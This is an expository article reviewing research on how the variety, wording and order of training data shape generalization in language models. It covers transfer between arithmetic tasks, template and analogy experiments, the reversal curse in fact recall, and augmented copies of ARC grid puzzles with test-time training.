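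Their networks were small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each learned between 1 and 16 tasks with whole numbers, such as addition or reversing the digits. The researchers then gave each network 20 examples of a new task, finding the predecessor of a number (the number one below it). The table gives the resulting accuracy in percent. The successor task, which asks for the number one above, mattered a great deal.

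| Earlier training | Accuracy on predecessor |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 4 tasks, without successor | 0.3 |
| 8 tasks, including successor | 72.2 |
| The same tasks with successor removed | 16.6 |
| 16 tasks, including successor | 21.0 |
| 16 tasks, with twice as much training | 36.1 |

Going from 8 tasks to 16 made the result much worse, even though the 16 still included successor. Doubling the training gave each of the 16 tasks about as much practice as each of the 8 had received, but recovered less than a third of the drop. The rest presumably comes from competition between tasks inside a small network. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which varied by 10 points or more, but the main differences are too large for that variation to explain.

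Other new tasks benefited much less. After training on 8 tasks and 20 examples of the new one, the networks scored 8 percent on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), 1 percent on least common multiples and zero on sorting. In a parallel experiment on properties of permutations (orderings of a list), accuracy on new properties rose from 17 to 34 percent as the number of training properties went from 1 to 16. But a network with no earlier training did just as well, so the rise is not clear evidence that variety helped.

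These results are compatible with the string experiments. The replacement rules all need the same method, so each new rule gives the model more practice at finding and replacing. Sorting and addition need different methods, so training on one takes time away from the other. It therefore makes sense to check whether a new kind of problem shares a calculation with the problems the model should learn to solve before adding it to a training set.

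### Real instruction data

Most pretrained models could already replace one string with another, so testing the string result on one required a harder task. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 examples, varying the number of rules. With few rules, the model learned only to leave a sentence unchanged when it didn't contain the word to be replaced, but with more rules it began to carry out both steps on new words.

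Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, extended the work to algebra and then to data that developers use. In the algebra task, the model had to apply a rule such as *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) somewhere in a long expression. Mistral-7B did better on new rules when its 50,000 training examples covered more rules, even though it saw fewer examples of each.

For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which had already been trained on a large amount of code. With 20,000 coding examples, it averaged 64.2 percent on four measures. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with general instructions from a collection called Alpaca raised the average to 67.1 percent, slightly above the 66.4 percent it reached with 75,000 coding examples. Replacing 5,000 instead gave an average of 64.5 percent.

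The evidence for such a large saving is thin. Nearly all the improvement came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the score rose from 62.2 to 68.3 percent, or ten more problems solved. On the other set, MBPP, the score fell from 75.7 to 75.4. (The remaining two measures use the same problems with stricter checks.) The researchers also tried five proportions of general instructions, and the best of five scores tends to be partly luck. Still, a second coding model, CodeQwen-7B, showed a similar pattern, with a larger gain from replacing 2,000 examples than from replacing 4,000, so a little general data probably does help.

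They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and replaced part of it with general instructions from OpenOrca. The scores below are averages in percent.

| Training data | Instruction following | Other tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 25.3 | 47.3 | 39.1 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 43.9 | 49.0 | 44.9 |
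| 80,000 UltraInteract | 24.7 | 51.6 | 41.7 |
| 60,000 UltraInteract, 20,000 OpenOrca | 42.3 | 51.2 | 45.9 |

Overall, 20,000 mixed examples beat 80,000 narrow ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity, but the middle columns support a weaker conclusion. The mixed data greatly improved instruction following, which the general instructions train directly. On the other tests, the 80,000 narrow examples did better than the 20,000 mixed ones, and at 80,000 examples mixing made almost no difference. Much of the overall gain therefore came from teaching a skill that the narrow data lacked, and is weak evidence about transfer to new forms of mathematics or coding problem. The results show no sudden jump like the one at 400 rules.

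### Template tasks

The string experiments show that variety can lead a network to a general procedure, but they don't explain why. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) proves a result about this for simpler problems made from templates. A *template* is a string of fixed symbols and placeholders, and replacing each placeholder with a symbol produces a problem. Every occurrence of a placeholder gets the same symbol, different placeholders get different symbols, and none of the new symbols may already be in the template. The template *ααβST*, where the Greek letters are placeholders, can produce *QQRST* but not *QQQST*.

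Every template has a label, which is the correct answer to all the problems made from it. In the simplest task, *αα* has the label +1 and *αβ* has the label −1, so the network must recognise whether two symbols are the same. It might train on *AA*, *BB*, *AB* and *BA*, and then have to label *CC* and *CD*. It can work out these labels if it has learned the relation between the two positions, but not if it has only learned facts about the letters *A* and *B*.

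Word problems can have templates too. "If *α* gives *β* 5 *γ*, how many *γ* does *β* have?" has the label 5 regardless of who the people are or what they exchange. In the uniform problem, the school and the garments could be placeholders, but the numbers 40, 15 and 10 would have to stay fixed because each template has a single answer. The theorem therefore covers new names in a fixed sentence, but not new numbers or a gardener's problem with a different sentence structure.

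The proof depends on which strings a network treats as similar. In a plain fully connected network, which has no built-in way to compare one position with another, similarity depends on how many positions contain the same symbol in both strings. *CC* and *CD* have no symbols in common with *AA*, *BB* or *AB*, so the network cannot tell *CC* from *CD*. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that such networks fail on unseen symbols however much training data they get.

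Attention, an operation in transformers, compares the positions within a string to each other. In *AA* the two positions match, and in *AB* they do not. Replacing *A* with *C* changes neither fact. If the training data contains enough different symbols, all the strings from one template have nearly the same pattern of similarity to the rest of the data. The network's output for *CC* is then close to the average label of the *αα* strings in the training set, which is +1.

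The theorem puts a limit on the error. Let *z* be a template with the label *f*\*(*z*), let *x* be any string that fits it, including one with unseen symbols, and let *f̂*(*x*) be the trained network's output. Then

|*f̂*(*x*) − *f*\*(*z*)| ≤ *C*√(log(1/*δ*)/*n*) + *C*√(1/*ρ*)

with probability at least 1 − *δ* − exp(−*cn*). Here *n* is the number of training examples, *δ* is a small probability of failure that one can choose, and *C* and *c* are constants that depend on the task and the network's settings. The remaining quantity, *ρ*, measures the variety of the symbols:

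*ρ* = min over templates *z* and symbols *t* of 1/P(*t* replaces a placeholder in *z*).

In other words, *ρ* is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol has of appearing in a problem from any template. If a template has one placeholder and 1,000 names fill it equally often, *ρ* is 1,000. If the name Alice appears in half the problems, *ρ* can be no higher than 2, even if thousands of other names share the other half.

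More examples shrink the first term but not the second. Multiplying the training set by 100 while using the same names in the same proportions cannot push the limit below *C*√(1/*ρ*), and halving that term takes four times as much variety. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not imply that a network trained on few names must fail. Because *C* is unknown, researchers also cannot use the formula to work out how many names they need.

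The proof also requires conditions that no working language model meets. The number of templates must be finite, no string may fit two of them, and each must end with the same marker. The transformer has a single layer and unlimited width. All its weights outside the last layer stay at their random starting values, and it uses cosine where ordinary models use other functions. Boix-Adserà and colleagues conjecture that most other functions would work too.

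They also found a limitation when the answer is a symbol. Suppose the task is to repeat the input, and the network has trained on *A*, *B* and *C*. They proved that, as the internal representation of each symbol gets larger, the early stages of training stop improving the network's ability to repeat an unseen *D*. Adding one adjustable number to each attention unit fixes this. A similar change elsewhere in the unit cut the data needed for some template tasks by about a factor of ten. The problem rarely arises in this form for large language models, since their training has included nearly every symbol they will be given.

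*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves a threshold for how varied the training data must be for small transformers to learn to find a trigger symbol and copy the symbol after it. Copying from a fixed position works just as well on the training data, but the network avoids this shortcut if the data are varied enough. The variety required grows with the number of possible triggers, so it depends on the task even in this fully solved case.

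### Two matched sets

Sameness between two symbols is a very simple relation. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a task closer to what psychologists mean by analogy. For example, Ana manages Ben and audits Cara, while in another company Xavier manages Yusuf and audits Zoe. If Ana's counterpart is Xavier and Ben's is Yusuf, who is Cara's? The answer is Zoe, and it depends only on the relations because the names contain no clue.

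Their networks learned about 20 entities in two sets of ten. Within the first set, every ordered pair of entities had a relation, which the researchers picked at random from 10,000 labels. The second set had exactly the same relations between the corresponding entities. Training included three types of fact:

- single relations, such as "Ana manages Ben";
- two relations in a row, such as the person audited by the person Ana manages;
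- correspondences, such as "Ana's counterpart is Xavier".

The researchers held out 10 percent of the two-step facts and 10 percent of the correspondences. Because there are only ten correspondences, the standard setting tests analogy on just one, and the results are averages over three runs. The reported curves are therefore better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

The standard one-layer network first learned the training facts, then began to answer the held-out two-step questions, and only later found the held-out counterpart. A researcher who stopped training once the network had fitted its data would have concluded that it could not do analogies.

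Minegishi and colleagues then looked at how the network found the counterpart. The network represents each entity by an *embedding*, a list of 128 adjustable numbers that can be treated as a point in space. These points start in random positions. During training, the two sets of points gradually took on the same shape, presumably because the same relations had to work in both. The researchers tracked this by adding up the squared distances between counterparts, a quantity called the Dirichlet energy, which fell substantially before the network's answers improved.

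The network also has an embedding for the symbol *f*, which means "counterpart of". Attention brings the embedding of the source entity, *e*ₛ, to the position of *f*, and the network adds the two together. The result lies close to the target entity, *e*ₜ:

*e*ₜ ≈ *e*ₛ + *f*

A made-up example in two dimensions shows why the shapes have to match. Ana is at (1, 2), Xavier at (4, 3), Ben at (2, 0) and Yusuf at (5, 1). Adding (3, 1) takes Ana to Xavier and Ben to Yusuf, so training can set *f* to (3, 1). If Cara is at (0, 1), adding *f* gives (3, 2). If the second set has the same shape as the first, Zoe is at that point, and the network gets the right answer without having seen Cara and Zoe paired. If the shapes differ, no single value of *f* works for everyone, and the network has to memorise each pair.

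This is a concrete candidate for what a schema might be inside a network, but the evidence is mostly correlational, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. A stronger test would alter the embeddings directly and check whether the answers change as the equation predicts.

### When the networks failed

Finding counterparts was much more fragile than combining two relations. With 100 relation labels instead of 10,000, the networks never learned to find counterparts, probably because many pairs then share a label, which makes it harder to identify an entity by its relations. Each set has 90 ordered pairs, and 90 random draws from 100 labels produce only about 60 different ones, while draws from 10,000 labels give almost every pair its own.

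The networks also failed when the researchers held out 90 percent of the correspondences, which in the standard setting leaves one known pair from which to infer the other nine. Removing many of the single relations had the same effect. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers changed relations in one set so that they no longer matched those in the other. Training problems that share only part of their structure may therefore teach a network less about analogy than close matches do.

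Some failures came from the training process rather than the data. *Weight decay* pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, which usually discourages memorising. The networks found the counterparts sooner with values of 0.01 and 0.1, but never found them with a value of 1.0, although they still learned to combine relations. In one setting with 1,000 relation labels, the networks learned to find counterparts and then lost the ability as training continued. The two sets of embeddings drifted back out of alignment, and accuracy on the training facts did not reveal this.

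Larger networks were not reliably better. Networks with embeddings of 64 numbers almost never succeeded, those with 128 or 256 did so more often, and those with 512 had more difficulty again. Adding layers also hurt at first, when Minegishi and colleagues trained every network with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. When they tried several learning rates, the deeper networks did well. The learning rate therefore explains the poor results for depth and may also explain why the widest networks had difficulty, so the study does not show that large models are bad at analogy.

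To compare with pretrained models, the researchers put a miniature version of the puzzle in the prompts of two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The representations of counterparts moved closer together from layer to layer, and the probability of the correct answer rose at about the same point. Llama models and a set of analogies in ordinary language gave similar results. This suggests that aligned representations can also occur outside toy networks. But the models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning on matched problems would produce the alignment. The smaller Gemma was also sensitive to notation. It gave the correct answer a probability of 74 percent when brackets marked each entity and 9 percent without them.

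### The order of training

The networks in that study saw all their facts mixed together. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, asked whether it matters which facts come first. Their version of analogy uses three facts and a conclusion:

1. A chair is used for resting.
2. A sofa is used for resting.
3. A sofa is furniture.
4. Therefore, a chair is furniture.

The model trains on the first three facts for many pairs of objects and is tested on the conclusion. Xu and colleagues compared three schedules. The first mixed all the facts, the second taught both uses before the categories, and the third taught the chair's use and the sofa's category first and the sofa's use last. The table gives the percentage of conclusions each model drew.

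| Model | All facts together | Categories last | Sofa's use last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, artificial facts | 100 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3-1B | 73 | 86 | 53 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 85 | 72 | 33 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84 | 75 | 34 |

All three schedules contained the same facts, but leaving the sofa's use until last always gave the worst result. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's internal representations. If the model learns early that chairs and sofas have the same use, it gives them similar representations. When it then learns that a sofa is furniture, the change also affects the chair. If it learns about the chair's use and the sofa's category first, nothing connects the two objects, so their representations stay unrelated. It can later learn the sofa's use by adjusting its output, without making the two representations more similar.

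They prove this for a simplified one-layer network. With joint training, or with the categories last, the cosine similarity between the two representations approaches 1, so they point in nearly the same direction. With the sofa's use last, it approaches 0 and the network does no better than guessing. This difference results partly from the proof's assumption that only the final layer changes in the second phase of training. GPT-2 had no such restriction, and it still failed with the sofa's use last. Its average similarity was 0.995 with joint training, 0.80 with the categories last and 0.43 with the sofa's use last.

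The results for pretrained models are less clear. Those models had already learned a good deal about chairs and sofas, which may be why even the worst schedule reached 53 percent with Llama. Forgetting could also contribute to the gap. A model that spends its last training phase learning what things are for may lose some of the categories it learned earlier, and then it cannot use them to make inferences. A repeat of the experiment should check whether the model still classifies the sofa correctly at the end of training.

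Joint training and categories-last training each worked best on some models, so the table gives no reason to prefer either. The results do suggest that material showing what two kinds of problem have in common should not come last. For the uniform problem, that would mean mixing school and garden problems from the start, instead of teaching a new method on school problems alone and adding garden problems later. This is a conjecture, since Xu and colleagues tested facts about objects, not methods for solving problems.

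The same mechanism can spread mistakes. The success rate counts conclusions that follow the pattern, whether or not they are true. Dolphins and tuna both swim, and tuna are fish, so a model that scored 100 percent on this test would conclude that dolphins are fish. Training sets for analogy therefore need some pairs that look alike but have different answers.

Xu and colleagues also applied their theory to chains of two facts. If A leads to B and B leads to C, a model should be able to infer that A leads to C. GPT-2 did so in 99.7 percent of cases when the training data included statements linking each B to itself ("B is B"), and in none without them. These statements teach the model that B as an answer and B as the start of a new question are the same thing.

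### Planning a larger training run

The figure of 400 rules comes from one small network and one task, so it isn't a suitable target for a language model, but the method of finding such a figure does carry over. Suppose a developer can obtain 8,000 word problems. One copy of the model could train on 10 problem forms with 800 problems each, a second on 40 forms with 200 each, and a third on 160 forms with 50 each. The test would contain only forms that are absent from all three sets. A second series with 50 problems per form, for totals of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 problems, would help show whether any improvement came from more forms or from less repetition. Counting each school as a separate form would defeat the purpose, as the rules with repeated letters did.

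Recent work on larger models generally favours more variety, though the comparisons seldom isolate its effect. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 artificial problems of four types, all related to programming. The model improved more on competition mathematics than after training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The benefit therefore extended to a different subject, but the two training sets differed in source as well as variety.

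*EnvFactory* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 simulated environments. All three did better on unseen tasks as the number of environments grew. Going from 75 to 85 environments helped less than going from 50 to 75, which the researchers report as diminishing returns. But one would expect adding 10 environments to help less than adding 25, even if every environment were equally useful.

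The training method can decide whether variety helps. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), robot-control models that practised too few tasks got worse at tasks outside their training. With more tasks, they improved instead, by up to 58 percentage points with familiar objects in new scenes and up to 39 points when the objects were also new. This shift from loss to gain occurred only with methods that use a critic, a second network that estimates how well an action will turn out. Adding scenes helped most with new scenes and adding objects helped most with new objects, but only adding objects produced a gain on both.

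## Teaching facts that can be recalled under new wordings

In the experiments so far, models had to apply a method to a new problem. Models can also fail simple questions that only require recalling a fact from their training text, even when they have learned the text well enough to recite it. This would be a problem, for example, for a company that trains a model on its manuals and expects it to answer customers' questions. Rewording the training text can correct some of these failures but has no effect on others.

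### Invented biographies

A model that knows where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned this from a biography or from a copy of the question. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people to rule out the second possibility. Each had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one fact per sentence, and chose each sentence from about 50 templates.

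Allen-Zhu and Li trained a network with GPT-2's design and 124 million weights on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same types of question about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on the other half (percent) |
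|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a standard order | 9.7 |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41 |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

The network in the first row could complete the biographies almost perfectly, so it had memorised them. Even a network with 682 million weights that saw each biography 1,350 times could not answer the questions. Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing their wording, but the best result needed both.

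Allen-Zhu and Li explained the difference by *probing*. They kept almost all of the network's weights fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict a fact from the network's internal state at a given point in the biography. When each person had one biography in the standard order, the classifier's accuracy in predicting the employer was nearly 100 percent at the word just before the employer's name, but only about 2 percent at earlier points. The network had apparently tied the employer to the sentences before it, as if it had learned that anyone born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta. A question contains only the person's name, so it lacks those details. The classifier did better on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, with an accuracy of 33 percent.

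After the network had trained on five shuffled wordings, the classifier could predict all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them, because the network had tied them to the name. Shuffling probably has this effect because the employer sometimes comes before the birth date and the university, so the network can't rely on those two facts to predict it, while the name always comes first. In a second test, the network received only the name, and the classifier's accuracy closely matched the network's accuracy on questions.

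The benefit also spread to people whose biographies had not been varied. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the network on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. This is transfer, since the way of storing facts that the network learned from the celebrities' biographies also worked for other people. However, replacing the celebrities with general text from the WikiBook collection did not help, so the varied text had to resemble the biographies whose recall it was meant to improve.

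Fine-tuning on questions may come too late in training. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people with the biographies from the start, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6 percent, even though each person had only one biography. Questions made up 80 percent of that mixture, far more than in ordinary training data. The order of training mattered in a similar way in Xu and colleagues' work on chairs and sofas.

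### Rewording in larger models

Recent work on larger models supports rewording, though the gains are smaller. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test on facts from Wikipedia. Repeating the source texts and adding questions raised the score by 3.2 percent, and adding rewritten texts as well raised it by 6.9 percent. Smaller gains are to be expected because many facts in Wikipedia also appear elsewhere on the web in other words. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that rewriting text on a large scale with a few carefully designed prompts outperformed several more complicated methods.

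In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) found a partial substitute for paraphrasing that takes less work. They replaced a random share of the words in each training text with other words from the model's vocabulary, and drew new replacements on every pass. The model still had to predict the original next word, but it could not rely on the exact words before it, as probing had shown models doing with the biographies. Across four sets of documents, Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on questions rose from 17.6 percent with ordinary training to 27.7 percent with this method. On descriptions of 24 invented companies, replacing words in the original text worked at least as well as ordinary training on nine or ten times as much text, most of it paraphrases. Combining the two techniques worked best. But the model still got nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong on average, so neither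 technique guarantees that a model with 7 billion weights will learn a manual.

Training on more formats can make recall worse if a network has too little capacity. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained networks of 35 million weights on facts about 15,000 invented people, with ten phrasings for each kind of fact. A network trained only on biographies could complete 83.8 percent of the facts in them. When the training data also contained the same facts as questions and answers, this fell to 18.8 percent, while accuracy on the questions was nearly 100 percent. The network had evidently stored many facts in a form it could use to answer questions but not to complete biographies.

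To see how much of the drop came from storing everything twice, Howe and Wingate gave each format its own vocabulary, which made sharing impossible. That network completed 51.5 percent of the biography facts. Ordinary joint training was therefore worse than no sharing, because the two formats competed for the same weights. The researchers had chosen the number of people to strain the capacity of a network this size, and a large model may have enough capacity for both formats. Still, someone who adds questions to a small model's training data should check that the model can still recall facts in their original form.

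### The reversal curse

Every question about the invented people gave a name and asked for a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) also tested the other direction, giving a description and asking for the name. They invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each. The name always came before the description for 30 of the facts, and always after it for another 30. They then tested the model in both directions with new wordings.

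| Order in training | Same order in the test (percent) | Reverse order (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Training on paraphrases helped the model recall facts under new wordings as long as the order stayed the same. When the order was reversed, the model failed completely and gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Using a larger model, a different model family or a dataset of 40,000 examples made no difference. Neither did including a third set of 30 facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such facts are reversible. Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li independently found the same failure in networks trained from scratch, so it is not specific to fine-tuning.

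The way language models train explains why 30 paraphrases were no better than one. A model predicts text from left to right. If *A* is the name and *B* the description, each name-first sentence raises *p*(*B* | *A*), the probability of the description given the name. A paraphrase changes the words around the two, but *A* still comes before *B*, so it raises the same probability again. The question "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" depends on *p*(*A* | *B*), which none of these sentences trains. Probability theory connects the two through Bayes' rule,

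*p*(*A* | *B*) = *p*(*B* | *A*) *p*(*A*) / *p*(*B*),

but nothing in the training procedure forces a network's predictions to obey it. Shuffling the sentences of a biography does not solve the problem either, because the person's name still comes first.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a simplified one-layer network. Suppose the network learns who each woman's husband is, for example that Alice's husband is Bob. Its weights can be written as a grid with a column for each input name and a row for each output name. Training increases the weight in Alice's column and Bob's row. The answer to the reverse question, who Bob's wife is, depends on Bob's column, where training leaves the weights for all the wives equal, so the network can only guess among them.

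Their remedy is to add training sentences that contain no new information. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 randomly matched couples and included statements such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy on questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" rose from about zero to about 50 percent, although no training sentence gave the answer. Xu and colleagues' "B is B" statements had a similar effect on chains of facts.

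This remedy is too fragile to rely on. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent when the "names" were short numbers but 10 percent for longer names such as Catalina. It also varied from 12 to 55 percent depending on the strength of weight decay. The simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. The model learned to copy instead, and often answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

A more direct solution is to train on the other order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) automatically reversed each text, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and trained on both versions. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that other training methods that reduce the problem work only if the model has to predict the missing name during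 training. The internal representations suggested that the models store the two directions as separate entries, so a model that answers both questions may have learned two facts where a person would see one.

The curse is milder for real facts. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it could name a parent 79 percent of the time, but when they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 percent of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because they had selected pairs for which the first question worked, and GPT-4 may have avoided some questions about private individuals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that later models still have the problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts in its benchmark but often failed to recall them, especially when the facts were rare or the question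 was reversed. Letting the models reason before they answered recovered many of these facts.

### Facts in the prompt

Models do not have this difficulty when the fact is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. In a test on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the model had to choose which of four names matched a reversed description. It was right nearly every time with the documents in the prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names it had been trained to predict, and those were wrong.

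Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to draw inferences from text in its prompt to improve its training data. They prompted a model to restate and reverse each sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also produced "zax are shorter than trillips". They also gave a model the whole training set and asked for everything that followed from a given document combined with the rest. After fine-tuning on the original documents and these inferences, the model did about as well on questions that reversed the celebrity facts as it had with the documents in its prompt.

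The added data contained the reversals, so calling this transfer to reversed questions would be misleading. With this method, the reasoning happens when the data is prepared rather than when the question is asked. That is still useful because nobody has to supply new facts, but a test of transfer would need kinds of inference that the augmentation left out.

The results were less extreme when the facts supported one another. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Here ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have read that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds. Adding inferences to the training data improved the results further, often beyond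 those with the documents in the prompt, and helped even with plain rewordings of the training facts. The hardest questions were about categories for which the documents stated only the larger category they belonged to. The model should have been able to infer their other properties from this, but even putting the documents in the prompt barely helped.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that rewordings of a fact work better as separate training examples. If a document states a fact and then restates it, the model can predict the second version from the first, so training on the second does little to store the fact in the model's weights. Splitting the augmented documents into single sentences consistently improved the results.

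### Do added inferences help with other facts?

In the biography experiments, varying some people's biographies helped with everyone else's. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether training on inferences from one set of facts similarly helps a model draw inferences from another. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate hierarchies of invented categories and added written-out inferences for the first one only. The model did no better on the second hierarchy than after ordinary fine-tuning.

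The two studies differ in model size and training stage, among other things, but the most important difference is probably what had to transfer. Allen-Zhu and Li's network needed a general way to attach stated facts to names. The second hierarchy required conclusions that no text had stated, and a model that answers immediately has no chance to work them out.

Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also trained the model to reason before answering, using reinforcement learning on questions about the first hierarchy. This training did carry over to the second hierarchy. The model could recall two facts, such as that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, and combine them to reach a conclusion. On questions of this kind about the first hierarchy, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt.

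Pure reversals remained difficult. With the invented celebrities, the model guessed and checked. Given a description of a record-breaking free-diver, it went through the names it remembered, recalled what each person was known for and stopped when one matched. Each step went from name to description, the direction it had learned in training. Its accuracy was well above that of the fine-tuned model, which failed even with 16 attempts, but far below the accuracy with the documents in the prompt. The dataset contained only 120 names, and the researchers had specifically trained the model to produce them. Such a search would be much less likely to succeed among all the people in an encyclopedia.

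Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the question requires no deduction. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes this partly to the extra computation and partly to the model writing down related facts, which makes the right answer easier to retrieve.

### What to write out

The table applies these results to the fact that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*.

| Question | Does rewording the fact cover it? | What to add to the training data |
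|---|---|---|
| "Which film did Daphne Barrington direct?" | Usually | Several wordings in separate examples, with the surrounding facts in different orders |
| "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" | No | Sentences that give the film first and her name afterwards |
| "Has Daphne Barrington directed a prize-winning film?" (another text says that the film won a prize) | Unreliably | The conclusion itself, or training in reasoning before answering |

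Five shuffled wordings were enough for Allen-Zhu and Li's small network, but real documents are less regular than the biographies it was trained on. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites their figure but uses 200 to 300 short documents for each invented entity in each language, to imitate how facts appear in ordinary text. A developer can find a suitable number of wordings by adding more until accuracy on held-out wordings stops rising.

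Reversals are easy to add because each fact needs only a few. Conclusions that combine facts are harder to cover. A manual with 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs, and although most pairs imply nothing of interest, there are too many to check. It makes sense to write out the conclusions that users are likely to need and leave the rest to a model that reasons before it answers. If the relevant pages fit in the prompt, a capable model will usually do better with them there than with fine-tuning alone. Small models use documents in the prompt less dependably. On some of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, including those that required combining two facts, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the documents in its prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning.

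## Training on transformed copies of visual puzzles

Paraphrases and reversed facts take effort to write and check, but a program can turn one coloured-grid puzzle into thousands of new ones, each with its correct answer. Researchers can therefore vary the number of versions widely and see when adding more stops helping. These puzzles also test new problem forms more directly than most word problems do, because each test puzzle has its own rule.

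### How the puzzles and their copies work

The researcher François Chollet published the first set of these puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of grids, often three, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. A grid has at most 30 by 30 squares in up to ten colours. The solver has to infer the rule from these examples and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every square is right, and the usual scoring allows two attempts. Like the letter-string analogies, the puzzles need almost no outside knowledge.

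Suppose the rule is that coloured squares fall to the bottom of the grid. The grids below show one example pair and three transformed copies, with B for blue, R for red, G for green and dots for black.

```
                     Input      Output

Original             B . .      . . .
                     . . R      . . .
                     . . .      B . R

Rotated              . . B      B . .
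(quarter turn        . . .      . . .
clockwise)           . R .      R . .

Reflected            . . .      B . R
(top to bottom)      . . R      . . .
                     B . .      . . .

Recoloured           G . .      . . .
(blue to green,      . . B      . . .
red to blue)         . . .      G . B
```

The program makes the same change to every grid in the puzzle, including the answer, so it never has to solve the puzzle. Recolouring doesn't change the rule, but the squares slide left in the rotated copy and up in the reflected copy. Those two copies are more than visual paraphrases because their rules are slightly different. Still, all the copies are about squares sliding to an edge, and no rotation will produce a puzzle about counting shapes.

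A grid has eight possible orientations, counting reflections. Even if black stays fixed, the other nine colours can be rearranged in 362,880 ways, so a puzzle can have up to 2.9 million versions. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common procedure for small networks that makes 1,000 versions by combining the orientations with random recolourings.

Transformed copies are also useful after training. A model can answer many versions of the same test puzzle, and a program can undo the transformation on each answer and pick the most common result. A high score may therefore be partly due to training on copies, voting over copies, or both.

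### Training on the test puzzle itself

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, made copies of the test puzzles as well. In *test-time training*, a model trains on the examples in a test problem just before answering it. Their method works as follows for a puzzle with three example pairs.

1. A program hides the output of one pair and presents the other two pairs as examples. Choosing a different pair to hide, or changing the order of the others, gives six exercises.
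2. The program rotates, reflects, recolours, shifts and enlarges these exercises to make up to 250.
3. The model trains on them, storing what it learns in a small set of extra weights called an adapter.
4. The model answers several transformed versions of the real question, and a vote selects two final answers.
5. The next puzzle gets a new adapter.

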